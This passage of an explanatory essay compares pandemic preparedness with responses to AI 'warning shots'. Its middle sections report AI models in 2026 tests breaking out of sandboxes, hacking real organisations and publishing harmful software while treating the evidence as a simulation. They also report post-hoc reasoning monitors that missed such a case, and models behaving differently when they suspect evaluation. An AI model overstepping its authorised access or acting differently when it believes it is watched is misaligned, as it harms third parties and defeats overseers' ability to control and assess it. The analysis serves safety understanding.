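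In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They took no position on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. They wrote that even a remote chance of this should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, which they believed had brought almost no benefit. Instead, the research continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and political division may have made the problem harder to solve. They conceded in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research.

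Yudkowsky and Soares also argued that people might draw the wrong lesson from an AI warning shot. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not attack so clumsily that people could stop it, so any disaster that humanity survives will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the danger was misuse and that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against it. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that politicians might use a minor disaster to ban superintelligence, much as American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so. But people in many governments would need to have the policy ready beforehand, which is close to what Kulveit and Leech advised.

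### What governments had done by late 2026

American policy on gain-of-function research has changed a great deal since Krakovna and Soares first wrote about it. In May 2024 the White House took a modest first step by extending special reviews to more experiments, in response to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

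President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14292. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function work under its *Implementation Update*. In June it said it would end support for such projects in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight and suspend the rest, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers.

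The permanent rules followed on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven include making it spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. Borderline projects can still receive federal funding if an independent board finds that they fall outside the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

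This is a serious response to the warning, but it falls short of what Soares asked for. The policy covers federally funded work and states that stopping privately funded work will require new legislation. It urges other countries to stop but cannot make them. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the new system is working.

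Scientists disagree about whether the rules are well aimed. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad definitions would impede work on infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

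In 2022 a commenter asked Soares whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his mind about warning shots. The executive order came nearly three years after that question and more than five years after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. That is not unusually slow for politics, and another participant in the same discussion said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform. But a government that took five years to act on an AI warning shot might not act until the four-year doubling in Christiano's slow takeoff was over.

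Funding for prevention did worse. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, less than the SARS epidemic of 2003 had cost. That money had been dropped by the time the plan was cut down to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, though Congress approved or considered some much smaller sums. Some people who followed the negotiations thought that supporters of preparedness had enough influence to get the money proposed, but not enough to protect it from competing demands. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council was still calling on Trump, in *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026), to restore the White House's biodefence capacity and update national strategies.

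The main international result is the Pandemic Agreement. The WHO's member states decided in December 2021 to negotiate it, and their assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications. It has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States has stayed out.

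The annex is hard to agree on because it is a bargain between countries with different interests. Governments would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. At a meeting in September 2026, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported some convergence but no consensus, and several delegations saw no reason to rush. On 2 November, Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported that France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, was joining the leadership of the talks. Governments now aim to have the text ready for the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize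 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Governments moved far faster after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. Within five months they had negotiated two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Everyone could agree on the cause, because the fallout across Europe came from one Soviet reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary scientists and lawyers, and both sides in the Cold War belonged to it.

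COVID-19 did far more harm than Chernobyl, in far more countries, and the WHO already existed to bring governments together. But governments could not agree on where the virus came from, and the dispute added to the hostility between the United States and China. The Chernobyl conventions also required less of governments. Warning neighbouring countries about an accident is a small obligation, while the pandemic annex affects who gets scarce vaccines and who profits from them.

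Even a severe accident with a known cause does not always lead to a treaty. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. After an AI disaster, even the cause might be unclear to governments, since the fault could lie with the model, the company that deployed it or someone who misused it.

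## How institutions have responded to warning signs from AI since 2023

Matthew Barnett, who had questioned Krakovna's comparison in 2020, later made a forecast almost opposite to hers. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued that events were already contradicting the usual assumption in stories about AI catastrophe, that an "inattentive humanity" does nothing serious until it is too late. That week President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, and Britain was hosting an international summit on the subject. Earlier in the year leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and Congress had held hearings. All of this happened while AI had done little harm and had hardly affected the economy.

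Barnett expected rules to get stricter as systems improved, because he thought people often think ahead and listen to experts, would see AI improve over years, and naturally care about not being killed by it. He also quoted Stefan Schubert's reply to a story in which the public forgets AI disasters as quickly as oil spills. Schubert thought people would react more strongly to AI because oil spills are well understood, while AI is new and gets more powerful every year.

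Barnett put the chance at 60–90% that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about clumsy rules than about a lack of rules. A 1998 US copyright law, for example, banned breaking digital locks even where the copying itself was legal, and some people think it discouraged research on cryptography.

President Trump revoked Biden's order, one of Barnett's main examples, in January 2025, on the first day of his new term. Several American states have since passed their own AI laws. The forecast about deception still has eight years before its deadline.

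### What developers learned from the incidents of 2026

Krakovna's first parallel was about learning from experience with weaker systems, and developers gained a lot of that experience in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people in nine of 43 runs. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during their own tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*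 (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Anthropic's models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve data. They ran without the usual safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside contractor had left it open by mistake when setting up the exercises. AISI had switched internet access on deliberately.

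In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless. The models differed a good deal:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
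- An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. In most reruns it kept going, so the good outcome may have been luck.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

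These findings support both sides of the 2020 debate. As Shah had predicted, the causes were familiar. Anthropic had described milder versions of both faults in earlier models and did not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. But the outcome was also close to what Krakovna feared, because knowing about the faults did not prevent the break-ins, and the checks before release did not reveal how severe the faults had become.

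In April Anthropic stopped making changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as rewarding cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this effort overlooked the tests, especially those run by outside partners. The company had prepared for the dangers it had in mind, much as British pandemic plans had prepared for influenza.

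Its response after the disclosures was quick. Within about a month it had done the following:

- paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and some of the riskier training
- installed a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen
- moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation
- asked outside testers to block internet access by default, state the limits of each exercise as instructions, and check that the task can be solved at all

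AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents, and one result suggests how a lesson might fail to carry over next time. The live monitors reliably caught them, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A monitor that relies on what a model writes about its intentions has the same weakness as a health service that looks only for visibly ill people.

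### Better results that are harder to interpret

Later models did better in tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

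However, Mythos 5.2 also suspects more often that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that this suspicion seemed to shape the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

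If the model never leaves the sandbox when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in a share *s* of scenarios, then it leaves in 3.1% / (1 − *s*) of the remaining scenarios. That is about 5% if *s* is 43%, still a big improvement on Mythos 5, but about 78% if *s* is 96%. Neither share was measured in the sandbox scenarios, so this only shows how much the result depends on the share in those scenarios, which Anthropic has not published.

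Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harmful things only after stating that their surroundings were not real. cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of suspicion's effect. The improvement is probably real, since newer Claude models also attacked less when AISI (2026) replayed its own incident. But those models, too, said more often that they were being tested.

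### What governments did before and after the disclosures

Krakovna's second parallel was about governments that see a warning and do little about it. The strongest American action of 2026 came before the incidents were public, so it cannot have been a response to them. The American dates in the first list come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

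Before the disclosures, or too soon afterwards to be a result of them:

- January 2026: California's SB 53 takes effect. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers get legal protection.
- June: an executive order calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.
- 12 June: the Commerce Department uses export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They return on 1 July.
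- 27 July: an amendment to the European Union's AI Act comes into force and postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

After the disclosures:

- September: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, which Reason criticised in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).
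- 4 October: Trump announces an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026).
- Early November: Trump says "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they don't leave the country far behind China, in remarks that Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026).
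- 19 November: he tells foreign leaders that AI's bad elements need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

The withdrawal in June shows that a government can take a powerful model off the market quickly when it wants to. This is more than Krakovna's argument would suggest, and it supports Martin's view that governments can act forcefully. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether officials changed anything because of the incidents.

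The European delay is weaker evidence of neglect than it may seem, because the postponed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and have little to do with a model that breaks out of a test. The delay still shows how a government can pass a law early and then put off applying it.

By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the federal response was mainly a task force and a bill that had not become law. Shah expected institutions to have years to decide about AI, and on that timescale it is too early to call this a failure. But Anthropic had already followed Mythos 5 with two newer versions. If each new model brings new problems, the time to decide may be closer to months.

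### Public concern, and the pandemic as a popular comparison

Krakovna's third parallel was that agreement on the problem would come late, but by the autumn of 2026 American opinion had moved further than she expected. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% said development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

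The public was much less united about the virus in March 2020. Barnett's forecast looks better than Krakovna's here, though people can be somewhat concerned about human survival and still give it little weight when voting. People who say AI is moving too fast may also be thinking of their jobs.

Institutions do not always share the public's view, however. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). Three weeks later he announced the task force. Many governments and their citizens were both slow to react in 2020, but in 2026 the American public seems more worried than its president, and the delay is more political than Krakovna described. That fits Wei Dai's expectation that AI risk would become a political issue.

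Many people encountered the COVID-19 comparison through a different argument from Krakovna's. In February 2026 the AI entrepreneur Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to recall February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd and the world was three weeks from changing completely. He thought AI was at the same "this seems overblown" stage of something much bigger than COVID-19. He said AI could already do the technical part of his job, and he expected the same in law, finance and medicine within a few years. He advised readers to pay for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day and build up savings.

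Someone could accept Shumer's argument and reject Krakovna's, or the reverse. Shumer predicts a sudden change that most people don't see coming, while Krakovna was writing about a gradual one that institutions foresee but fail to prepare for. She was also concerned with governments and companies, and his remedy is for individuals.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but...*, objected that an essay that opens with a pandemic is bound to frighten people. They argued that it encourages panicked, protective behaviour, which was not well judged even in the pandemic, and pressures legislators to restrict a technology that gives ordinary people new abilities. Their warning about overreaction is fair, and Barnett had a similar worry about hasty rules. But they object to the comparison's effect on readers, which does not settle whether institutions are prepared.

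Coogan objected in *AI Is Not Covid* that COVID-19 infections followed a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. Coogan expected AI to change society in a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. It would affect software long before surgery or teaching.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. When an epidemic has reached 5% of its eventual size, it is still growing at 95% of its original rate, so the eventual flattening did not help governments decide what to do in March 2020. Coogan's other point, that AI will reach different jobs at different times, is a better argument against Shumer, but it is much less effective against Krakovna, who assumed from the start that there would be time.

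### Whether the incidents were a warning shot

In 2026, some researchers who want to halt the development of more powerful AI listed eight criteria that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. The first seven concern the event, and the last concerns whether a policy is ready. The table applies these criteria to the incident in which Mythos 5 published harmful software.

| Criterion | What it requires | The Mythos 5 incident |
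|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Met |
| Timely | There is still time to act | Probably met |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Not met: nobody was hurt |
| Sudden | People experience it as one moment | Doubtful: similar reports came out over seven weeks |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need persuading | Partly: specialists had seen milder cases |
| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Mostly met, though a set-up mistake shared the blame |
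| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful: much of the response was better test security |
| Response available | A suitable policy is ready, with advocates | Partly: a bill exists but lacks enough support |

The incident does best on attribution, where the pandemic did badly, because the developer reported what its model had done. It does worst on emotional force. An AI-assisted pandemic, by contrast, would horrify everyone, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped cause it, and doctors would be using AI to fight it. The researchers concluded that a warning shot that meets every condition may well never come, and that governments should not wait for one.

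Another writer thinks this standard for a warning shot is too high. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating something because their own lives were not at risk. A single AI disaster could kill everyone, including them, so once they understand this they should treat AI the way they would treat a possible war. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

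The nuclear example is less encouraging than it sounds, since the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. Each also had reason to fear the other's weapons more than its own, and American and Chinese leaders may come to think about AI the same way. The pandemic gives only a little evidence about whether self-preservation makes leaders act early. Boris Johnson was in intensive care with COVID-19 two weeks after announcing the lockdown, so personal danger had not made him act early. But the risk to a man of 55 was small, and he may not have felt threatened until he was ill.

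The reply depends on politicians believing in the danger before they see it. A commenter doubted that argument alone would convince them, because most people change their minds about such things through emotion. He suggested vivid fictional scenarios, which can frighten people without anyone being harmed.
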